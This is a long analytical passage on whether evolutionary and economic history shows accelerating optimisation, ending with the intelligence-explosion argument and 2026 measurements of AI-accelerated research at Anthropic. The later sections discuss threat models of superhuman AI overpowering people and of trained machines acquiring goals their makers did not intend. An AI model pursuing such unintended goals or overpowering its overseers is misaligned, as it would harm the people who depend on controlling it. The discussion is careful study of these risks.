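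How much more they took from birds is less clear. Cayley and the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal studied birds' wings, and Lilienthal's measurements of curved wings gave the Wrights a starting point. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers steered their aircraft by twisting its wings. But Orville wrote in 1941 that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. They did not copy how birds propel themselves. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, while the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and propellers, which are rotating wings, for thrust.

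Their method of testing accounts for more of their speed. Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides and died after a crash in 1896. The Wrights' gliders produced much less lift than they had expected from published figures, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box. Within a few months they had tested about 200 model wings in it, with no risk to anyone, and had better figures. Later designers could start from those results, and people landed on the Moon 66 years after the first flight.

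## Whether the transitions form one pattern

The steps from natural selection to culture changed different things, although comparisons like the one between the Wright brothers and the ancestors of birds suggest a single trend towards faster search.

| Step | What searches | What lasts | Time per trial | The older process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A population whose members vary | Genes | A generation, from under an hour in some bacteria to about 25 years in humans | Stars and molecules still form by chance |
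| Lifetime learning | One animal's nervous system | Changed connections, until the animal dies | Seconds to minutes | Selection continues, and affects what animals learn easily |
| Internal models | A brain that predicts results | Better plans and habits, until the animal dies | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | Animals still learn from real attempts |
| Cumulative culture | Many people who copy and alter one another's work | Skills, tools and records | Seconds to years | Selection, learning and planning all continue |

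Learning shortened trials, and internal models shortened them further, but culture did not. Someone testing an improved canoe has to paddle it for as long as a lone inventor would. Culture instead made results last longer, which internal models had hardly done. "Faster" therefore means quicker trials at some steps and longer-lasting results at another, and nobody has measured all four steps in the same unit.

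### Hanson's test

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson drew a prediction from Yudkowsky's account of why history speeds up. He took Yudkowsky to mean that growth in capability depends mainly on which process is doing the optimising, such as natural selection or human brains with culture. On this reading, rare improvements to that process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, matter less, and ordinary inventions matter least. The largest accelerations should then coincide with the arrival of natural selection and of human culture.

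Hanson first compared this ranking with a list of the main events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5 billion), single cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), cells that probably reproduced sexually (1.1 billion) and animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of the five improved how selection works, and none introduced a new optimiser. He added that the first human culture is far less noticeable in the record than any of them.

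Two readers objected to that last remark. One pointed out that North America's large mammals disappeared at roughly the time people arrived, and the other that nobody finds pottery or particle colliders in older rocks. But humans may be conspicuous partly because they are recent. Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that if an industrial civilisation had existed much earlier in the past 540 million years, its traces might now be missing or hard to recognise. Natural selection probably began before there were cells to fossilise, so it could hardly have appeared on Hanson's list either. Hanson conceded that the record is poor, and this half of his test is weak evidence for either side.

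The other half uses economic history. Hanson counts three strong accelerations since human ancestors appeared, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. He finds them similar in size. On his reading of Yudkowsky, the first should be much larger than the others, and writing and science should explain the other two. Hanson thinks farming is more likely to have caused writing than the reverse, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Farming also began more than 6,000 years before writing. He doubts that scientific thinking caused the industrial revolution, since it had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guesses that industry instead needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

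Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought of deriving such predictions, because population and wealth are poor measures of how fast a process finds better designs. If a new type of wolf uses 10% more energy to hunt 20% better, it can replace the old type and still leave fewer wolves, because the supply of prey is limited. Better weapons can likewise spread without population growth. Yudkowsky would test whether sex sped up selection by measuring how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He did not know whether sex should lead to more species or fewer. He thought farming mattered mainly because it supported a hundred times as many brains and allowed people to specialise.

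The wolf example is sound, but if we cannot infer the speed of optimisation from fossils and populations, we also cannot use them to confirm that sex or science raised it. Hanson similarly said that anyone who can't connect a theory to the historical record needs other data to be confident in it. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted only coarse predictions from his theory, such as whether progress in machine intelligence would fall within the narrow range that allows a gradual rise. Another reader observed that calling that range narrow already assumes some estimate of how likely the alternatives are.

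### Growth modes

Hanson's claim that the three accelerations were similar comes from his earlier work on economic growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over two million years. He described this history as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady doubling time. For comparison, he added an earlier mode in which the largest animal brains grew. The version he preferred gave these figures:

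| What doubles | Doubling time | When the mode became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brain | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – |
| World product of foragers | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| World product of farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| World product of industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

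An old mode x and a new mode y combine in this model as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, the two add up. A larger a makes the change from one mode to the next sharper, and a smaller a makes it more gradual. Hanson's best-fit values of a were 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which both helped farming and replaced it.

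If the next mode sped up by one of the three factors in the table, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called the estimate remarkably precise and found it hard to avoid concluding that a dramatic change was likely within a century. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, a later version, says in its abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

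The precision depends on the choice of model. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. By the same reasoning, that model gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. When Hanson fitted both models only to data from before 1900, it predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the following century, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. The actual growth was 37-fold.

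Growth since then has not followed the preferred model either. In 2020, when the farming and industrial modes should have contributed equally, the formula implies a growth rate halfway between theirs, with the economy doubling about every 12.5 years. But the economy took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to a study by David Roodman for Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation.

Hanson's popular IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, has a related problem. It gives speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and says that an economy now doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The shorter times follow only if the calculation starts from the six-year doubling time that Hanson expected industry to reach.

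In *Robin Hanson*, a message introducing one of Hanson's articles to a mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (2004) noted a tension with another of Hanson's essays. He quoted Hanson's view that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even technologies as widely useful as the computer, and wondered how a new technology could then push growth into a much faster mode. Hanson's answer in the article is that machines able to do nearly all human work would remove a limit that computers left in place, the slow growth of the human population.

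### Brains and money on one curve

The first doubling time in the table combines two trends. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body size, or more exactly to body volume raised to the power 2/3, doubled about every 50 million. In doublings per million years, the largest brain therefore grew at

(2/3)/70 + 1/50 ≈ 0.0295,

or one doubling every 34 million years.

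The brain figures measure the largest brain of any species. The figures for foragers are essentially a count of people, because they rest on an assumption in Hanson's source that income per person stayed near subsistence. World product has depended heavily on output per person only in the last two centuries or so. Brain size can double without any increase in the number of animals, and it need not change when an economy doubles.

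Comparing doubling times does not avoid the problem of units. If the largest brain doubles in volume every 34 million years, its diameter doubles every 102 million, because volume grows with the cube of diameter. Measured by diameter, brain growth would be about 450 times slower than foragers' growth, instead of 150. Neither measure is more correct, because brain tissue and people have no common unit. Hanson himself says that brain size is not directly comparable with world product, and in IEEE Spectrum he calls the earlier modes very speculative.

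That leaves two speed-ups between comparable quantities, and there is little evidence for one of them. Hanson's forager figures start with about 10,000 people two million years ago and end with about four million when farming began. That is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, so his result depends almost entirely on these two figures. His only estimate in between, half a million people, fits the curve well, but it covered the whole period from 1 million to 500,000 BC, and Hanson placed it in the middle.

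Hanson's later post *Testing My Growth Model* cites archaeological evidence in support of his model, which has no room for a separate revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. Many archaeologists once believed in such a revolution. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that modern behaviour had developed gradually in Africa over some 300,000 years, and later finds of early stone-tipped spears and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan also suggested gradual change. This evidence counts against that one revolution but doesn't measure growth rates, so it would fit equally well if growth had accelerated continuously, with no separate modes.

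### Steps or a smooth acceleration

The main rival to Hanson's modes is hyperbolic growth, in which a larger economy grows at a faster rate. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to size:

dy/dt = ky², so y = 1/(k(T − t)).

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and y becomes infinite at time T. Growth might follow this pattern because more people have more ideas, which allow the world to support still more people. In that case, growth would accelerate even if whatever does the searching stayed the same, and the rise of farming and the rise of industry might be steep parts of one curve.

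*Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since the year 0, which took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. That looks more like continuous acceleration than a steady 900-year doubling followed by a switch to faster growth. But doublings have taken 20 years or more since the 15-year one ended in 1975. When Hanson tried fitting a hyperbola, the average error was 10%, and the curve reached infinite output in 2004.

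Roodman added random variation to the hyperbola in his 2020 study for Open Philanthropy. The median date for infinite output in his model was 2047. He did not expect output to become infinite, and took the result as a sign that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could also collapse.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also from 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted that the figures for early periods are good enough to establish continuous acceleration. Roodman agreed in the comments that, with data this bad, sophisticated mathematics may give no more insight than informal argument. The estimate for the year 1, for instance, could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to hide a large change in the growth rate over the following centuries. The same uncertainty weakens the case for separate modes. Growth was clearly much faster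 after 1800 than before, and farmers clearly multiplied much faster than foragers, but the shape of the curve between those periods is unclear, and extrapolating to the next mode requires knowing that shape.

### Other lists of transitions

Biologists have listed the major steps in evolution for their own purposes, so their lists are a useful check on whether the transitions form one pattern. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions. They chose changes in how living things store and transmit information, many of which also combined units that had once reproduced separately into a larger one. For example, bacteria that had lived independently became parts of more complex cells. In order, the transitions led to molecules in compartments, chromosomes, the genetic code, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies, colonies such as those of ants, and human societies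 with language.

Szathmáry revised the list in 2015, adding plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues describe a stricter version by Matthew Herron, who counts only events that create a new kind of evolutionary individual. This excludes language, because people who talk to one another still reproduce separately, but includes the colonies of the Portuguese man o' war, a relative of jellyfish.

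Neither version includes brains. Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb proposed in 2006 that nervous systems should count as a major transition, because animals that learn from one another can pass on information without genes. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) notes that people have long considered nervous systems a plausible candidate, and argues for a broader definition that doesn't require a transition to create a new evolutionary individual.

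*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) argues that lists of transitions in cognition have a different weakness. They usually name abilities that seem important to people, such as imagination or the use of symbols. If an ability was useful as soon as it appeared, ordinary selection explains it and no special category is needed. If it was useful only to later descendants, its origin is a mystery, because selection does not favor traits for their future usefulness.

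Barron and colleagues therefore look for changes in how information flows through a nervous system. Such a change can spread because it makes the system more efficient or robust, and only later make new abilities possible. They propose five designs:

- **Decentralised:** a net of neurons with no brain, as in *Hydra*.
- **Centralised:** a brain that receives signals from the senses and sends commands to the body, as in flatworms.
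- **Recurrent:** a brain whose outputs loop back to earlier stages, as in insects. An insect can therefore keep a signal active for a while and make simple predictions about its own movements.
- **Laminated:** several looping systems that work in parallel and affect one another, as in vertebrates and octopuses.
- **Reflective:** a brain that can change its own flow of information to suit a task, which they find in humans.

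At the other extreme, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, recognise only two steps of the kind they study, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each requires a code that helps to specify its own reader. Genes, for instance, encode the molecules that translate them. A code is useless without a reader, so the two have to develop together. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that this makes such steps exceptionally hard.

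| List | Origin of life or its code | Nervous systems or learning | Internal models | Language or culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard Smith and Szathmáry | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Jablonka and Lamb | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Herron | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dennett | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barron and colleagues | Outside their subject | Yes, several steps | Only as part of other steps | Indirectly, through reflection |
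| Prokopenko and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only Dennett's four kinds of creature, which he defined by how they generate and test variants, match the series from natural selection to culture. The other lists differ from the series because they concern different questions. The series could therefore still be right, but it is only one way to divide up the history of life, and simply listing the largest events would not produce it.

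### Milestones chosen by hindsight

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known chart of accelerating milestones in 2005. For each event, from the origin of life to the personal computer, the chart plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present. Critics such as the biologist PZ Myers objected that people know recent events better and divide them more finely, so the chosen milestones cluster near the present whatever the true rate of change.

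Suppose a historian chooses ten milestones between a billion and 100 million years ago, ten more between 100 million and 10 million, and so on, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The time from each milestone to the next is then always about 21% of its age, so events from a billion years ago are about 200 million years apart, and events from a thousand years ago are about 200 years apart. These milestones form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes even if important events happened at a constant rate.

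Kurzweil replied by plotting milestones from 15 lists made by other people, and found much the same trend. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but not the criticism that everyone who makes such a list looks back from the present.

Hanson raised the same worry about his own series in the article that Finney passed on. He answered that a step counts only if the growth rate changes, which excludes fire, writing, cities, printing and electricity. This is a good defence for farming and industry, where the same quantity grows before and after the change. It is weaker for the start of the series, because Hanson had to choose which quantity to follow. Someone who followed the total mass of bacteria would have no reason to mark a transition at the first large brains.

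### Observers and difficult steps

Even carefully chosen milestones are subject to another selection effect, which nobody can avoid. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine the argument that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did. They imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still look back on an unbroken series of successes, so the fact that humans evolved may not show that their evolution was easy.

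Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people wake up in numbered rooms, ten for heads and a thousand for tails, and someone finds they are in one of the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the group that exists. All of the group would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before the room number is considered, so the probability of heads afterwards is 1/2.

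The self-indication assumption strongly favours theories on which intelligence evolves often, because they predict many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, which some people will find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, the biological evidence matters more, and the best evidence is a trait that evolved more than once. Any observers would find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, however rarely it evolves, but they would not necessarily find it in octopuses and crows too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, so complex learning and tool use probably did not need extraordinary luck to evolve from a simple nervous system.

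This evidence has gaps at the earliest and latest stages. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, so their origin could have been very unlikely. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, as some biologists think, there is much less reason to worry about this. No other species has reached human abilities, but humans may have prevented this by occupying the niche first, so the absence of rivals is weak evidence about how difficult the last stage was.

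The timing of evolution provides another kind of evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, humans would probably have appeared earlier. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the life of a star. Carter concluded that the typical time is much longer, and that intelligence evolved unusually fast on Earth. On his account, evolution had to pass one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable.

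Hanson used locks to illustrate how long hard steps take. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where the burglar succeeds, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the three hard ones take roughly a quarter of an hour each. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the other hard ones. Among hard steps, then, the time a step took on Earth is almost no evidence of how hard it was.

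If a planet is habitable for a time t_h and there are n hard steps, step m happens on average at

m·t_h/(n + 1)

on the planets where all of them happen. Hard steps should thus be spread fairly evenly through a planet's history. The chance that the last one comes as early as time t is (t/t_h)^n, so a large number of hard steps would make it surprising that Earth still has about a billion habitable years left. With seven, Shulman and Bostrom report, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early.

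They also infer that at most one hard step has probably happened since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Suppose there were seven hard steps, and the last was the appearance of humans. The other six could have happened at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them happened in the last 6 million is about 0.8%.

This even spacing is the opposite of the pattern that Vinge and Kurzweil describe. Nervous systems, internal models and cumulative culture all appeared within the last 600 million years or so, so close together that it is very unlikely that all three were hard steps. If the model is right, the long wait came before nervous systems, and once they existed, most of the series followed without extraordinary luck.

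Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They consider five popular candidates, the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These are about 840 million years apart on average, as the model predicts, and each seems to have happened only once. But a step can look unique without being improbable, because other lineages may have made it and died out, or the first to succeed may have taken the available niche. For example, biologists used to think that a complex cell had permanently incorporated a photosynthesising bacterium only once, over a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so independently about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have recognised a second case.

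Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to environmental conditions. People need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need nearly 88%. The atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. They present their explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

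Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps the hard steps. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen, for instance, began about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. If such delays add up to Δ, the expected time of the last step becomes

(n·t_h + Δ)/(n + 1).

For a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the original formula fits the date of human origins best with four hard steps. With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit is between two and three. Watson suggests that the hard steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells, followed by humans. He includes humans because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

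Both accounts weaken comparisons that divide the billions of years before brains by the few thousand years since farming. If much of the earlier period passed before there was enough oxygen or before a very unlikely event occurred, the ratio does not measure how quickly selection improves a design. Astronomers may eventually be able to tell the two accounts apart by looking for oxygen on other planets. If Watson is right, planets with oxygen-producing life should be so rare that telescopes will almost certainly not find one, whereas if there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should develop an oxygen-rich atmosphere, provided they stay habitable long enough. Oxygen alone would not be conclusive, because some chemical reactions produce it without life, but oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence of life.

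## The argument for a further transition to self-improving machines

The best-known argument for a further transition starts from the observation that designing machines takes intelligence, rather than from past trends. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

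Yudkowsky connected this idea to the history of life in 2008, and the philosopher David Chalmers set out a version with explicit premises in 2010. Combined, the argument goes as follows:

1. Natural selection has rarely changed how selection works, and brains have not redesigned brains.
2. People will eventually build a machine that is at least as good as they are at designing intelligent machines.
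3. That machine could redesign whatever does its thinking, or build a successor that thinks better.
4. Each improvement makes the machine so much better at design that the next improvement is at least as large.
5. No disaster, deliberate restraint or lack of motive stops the process.
6. Machines will therefore become far more capable than people, and the speed of past progress is a poor guide to how long this will take.

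Good did not need the premise about natural selection and brains. The premise affects only the claim about speed, because if the machinery of search hardly changed in the past, past progress cannot be used to estimate how fast progress is when that machinery does change.

To support the premise that people will build such a machine, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too, probably within centuries. The observer effects that Shulman and Bostrom describe weaken this argument. Chalmers adds that the method must be extendible, meaning that more of the same gives better results. Having children, for example, reliably produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot produce a superhuman child by putting in more effort.

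Chalmers calls the premise about successive improvements the proportionality thesis, and his evidence for it is thin. He notes that a modest difference in ability led Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. This shows that small differences in ability can matter a great deal. But it does not show that designers can reproduce and extend their own abilities, because Turing's computer was not a more capable designer than Turing.

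In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky accepts that a self-improving machine would still depend on some things it could not change, at first its machine code and ultimately the laws of physics. But these would not do the searching, whereas the human brain does. He also expects a threshold of ability below which a machine would make no progress in improving itself, just as a chimpanzee would make none if told to rewrite its own brain.

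The physicist Max Tegmark popularized the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). He calls a body "hardware" and the knowledge and skills that control it "software". In Life 1.0, such as bacteria, both evolve. In Life 2.0, such as humans, the hardware still evolves but individuals learn much of their software. Life 3.0 would design both. Tegmark admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. Mice might count as Life 1.1, because they learn but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as Life 2.1.

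The scheme is easy to remember, but it puts lifetime learning, internal models and culture into a single stage, though they changed different aspects of the search. It also describes what a form of life can redesign but not whether each redesign makes the next one easier, and the argument for a further transition depends on that.

### One equation and three futures

A simple equation makes the dependence explicit. Let I be the capability of the system that is improving, and t the time in years. Suppose that

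dI/dt = cIʳ,

where c is a constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into the speed of improvement. If r is 0, gains make no difference to whatever does the improving, as when natural selection improves claws. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

The following figures assume that I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year.

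| r | Solution | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 2 | 10 | No value, since I became infinite after 10 years |

If r is 0, capability grows linearly. If r is 1, it grows exponentially, doubling every 6.9 years. If r is 2, it grows hyperbolically, like the curves that Hanson and Roodman fitted to world output. In that case it reaches 100 after 9.9 years and becomes infinite after ten, so in practice the equation must fail before then.

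Yudkowsky gave an example of the last kind in 1996, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work and the researchers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

In this equation, growth can accelerate without exploding, as it does when r is 0.5, so evidence that progress has sped up is not evidence that r is greater than 1. If r is only slightly above 1, the explosion may be a long way off. For any r above 1, with the same starting point, I becomes infinite after 1/((r − 1)c) years. If r is 1.1, that is 100 years, and for the first 20 the curve is hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential.

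### What could fix r

In principle, anyone who can measure I can calculate r, because each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. But the result depends on the scale used. If capability grows linearly when measured as I, it grows with r = 0.5 when measured as I². Similarly, exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Scores on AI tests have no natural scale, so r has no definite value until someone specifies how large an increase in capability a doubling of the score represents.

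Most of the history from natural selection to culture cannot settle the value of r either. On Yudkowsky's account, evolution and human thought ran with almost no feedback into their machinery, so they are examples of r near 0 and do not show what r would be for a machine with such feedback. Comparing one process with another does not help, because both the constant c and the thing measured change between them. Sex, writing and science did provide such feedback, but nobody measured the rate of search before and after each one. Economic history comes closer, since a larger economy did support more inventors, but much of that feedback came from population growth.

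Records of a single technology, which show both the research effort and the results, are more useful. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues collected several in 2020. They found that keeping up the usual rate of doubling in the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Their model can be written as

dA/dt = cRA^(1 − β),

where A is the level of the technology, R is the research effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. They estimated β at 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the productivity of the whole US economy.

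Suppose that machines do the research and their total effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives A^(2 − β), so r is 2 − β. For chips, r would be 1.8, which means an explosion. For the economy, r would be −1.1, and each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

Neither number is a forecast, because doubling a chip's density is not equivalent to doubling a researcher's ability, and the economy includes work such as cutting hair and building houses. But the calculation makes the objection about diminishing returns precise. In this model, the feedback produces an explosion unless β is 1 or more. Showing that ideas get harder to find is not enough, since they also got harder to find for chips.

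### The steady progress of hominids

Yudkowsky considers a stronger version of the objection, that each equal step in intelligence might need exponentially more work than the last. He replies that natural selection put "roughly constant optimization power" into the hominid line and did not seem to need exponentially more time for each step.

If the selection pressure was constant, then steady progress rules out the exponential case. But it supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky wants. In the model above, steady progress from constant effort means that β is 1. If the improved brains then do the research, r is also 1, which gives exponential growth but no explosion. An explosion would require progress under constant selection to have accelerated.

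Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew faster in later hominin species. This supports Yudkowsky's argument only if selection pressure was constant, which is doubtful if culture made large brains more valuable over time. Fossils also show brain volume, and nobody knows how capability increases with volume. Finally, a three- or fourfold increase in volume is at most two doublings, which is very little evidence for the shape of a curve.

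A further gap between the evidence and the conclusion is that natural selection improved hominid brains by trying variants, without any hominid having to understand its own brain, whereas a machine that improves itself by design has to know which changes will help. Progress could be smooth for a blind search over millions of years but hard for a designer, or the reverse.

### Experiments, factories and competitors

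Faster thinking speeds up only the thinking part of research. Suppose a project spends 70% of its time on thinking and writing code, and 30% on waiting for experiments. If machines do the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the whole project runs 2.7 times as fast. If they do it a hundred times as fast, the project runs about 3.3 times as fast, which is close to the maximum because the experiments still take as long. Hardware imposes a similar limit, because a chip factory takes years to build however clever its designer is.

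A better researcher may also need fewer experiments, and the limit in this calculation applies only if the number stays the same. In AI research the main experiments are training runs, many of them small, and nobody has shown how far better judgement could reduce their number. The objection is good against claims that progress would take hours or days, but weaker against claims that it would take a few years.

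Hanson's main objection, made in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, is that no single project would be likely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He thinks most progress comes from many small innovations, which spread through trade, copying and people changing jobs. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might matter more, and that one machine's improvements to its own design might be useless to a rival with a different design.

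Events in 2026 fit Hanson's view fairly well so far. *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis dropped Google DeepMind from the leading group of AI laboratories in August, and that DeepMind was back at the front by late November. A lead that rivals can close in a few months is not a runaway lead. But the objection concerns who would benefit from a transition. If innovations spread quickly, every laboratory could accelerate together, and the equation would describe the whole industry.

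### The precedent in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that a superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They use the history of life in two ways.

One use of the earlier transitions is to make a sudden change in power believable. In one parable, gods who sponsor different species compete for control of the Earth. Two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that the game is nearly won. The other gods are baffled, because hominids have no armour, claws or poison. The parable has the same purpose as Yudkowsky's dialogue between Believer and Skeptic, and it has the same weakness, because readers know in advance who is right.

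The other role concerns the goals machines will have. Natural selection favoured genes that helped their carriers reproduce, but it produced people who use contraception and who like sweet tastes enough to invent calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training a machine to pursue a goal is likely to give it other goals, which its makers could not predict.

The philosopher William MacAskill replied that this comparison leaves out much of what developers can do. They can test a system in many invented situations, look for bad behaviour and retrain it, none of which natural selection did with early humans. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected that the book's claim that humanity gets only one chance relies on an abrupt jump in capability. She said Yudkowsky and Soares no longer make the detailed case for such a jump that Yudkowsky made in 2008.

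Max Harms, a colleague of Soares, answered Collier that the argument does not need a jump, because even gradual progress leads to a first moment when machines could overpower people. That is true, but the speed still matters a great deal, because gradual progress will give developers practice with systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one. They may get no such practice if r is well above 1. The book's conclusion could still be right without the recursion argument, but the book's confidence in it is harder to justify.

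### Doing the work and improving the searcher

By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the argument was no longer only about hypothetical machines. AI can speed up AI research in two ways. A model may do work that people would otherwise have done, such as writing code or running tests. The gains from this run out when there is no more human work to take over, unless the models doing the work also keep getting better. A model may also find a change to the training method, the data or the hardware that makes the next model a better researcher, which is the process the recursion argument describes.

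The amount of code is a poor guide to either. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out in July that it is hard to say how much more research gets done as a result.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' productivity. If half of a researcher's time goes on tasks other than coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of this other work, then even instantaneous coding could only double output. Since the reported increase was eightfold, the other work cannot be such a strict limit, and Kwa concluded that coding agents had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate assumes that the additional code is worth writing. Easier coding might instead let people test many more ideas without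 finding a higher proportion of good ones, in which case the eightfold figure would be a poor measure of progress.

### Anthropic at twice the speed

A better approach is to measure whether models are improving faster. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to unreleased models and internal data, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

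The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores and had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work.

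A doubled slope does not determine r, because a tool that gave every researcher a one-time doubling in productivity would also double the slope, with no further feedback. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.6 times as fast as before. Evidence of feedback would require the slope to keep rising as the models improved, and one year is a short time to see that.

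METR's report suggests that the models were mostly doing more of the daily work. Anthropic's staff said that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions were still minor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's view that there are "some signs" that such contributions will soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

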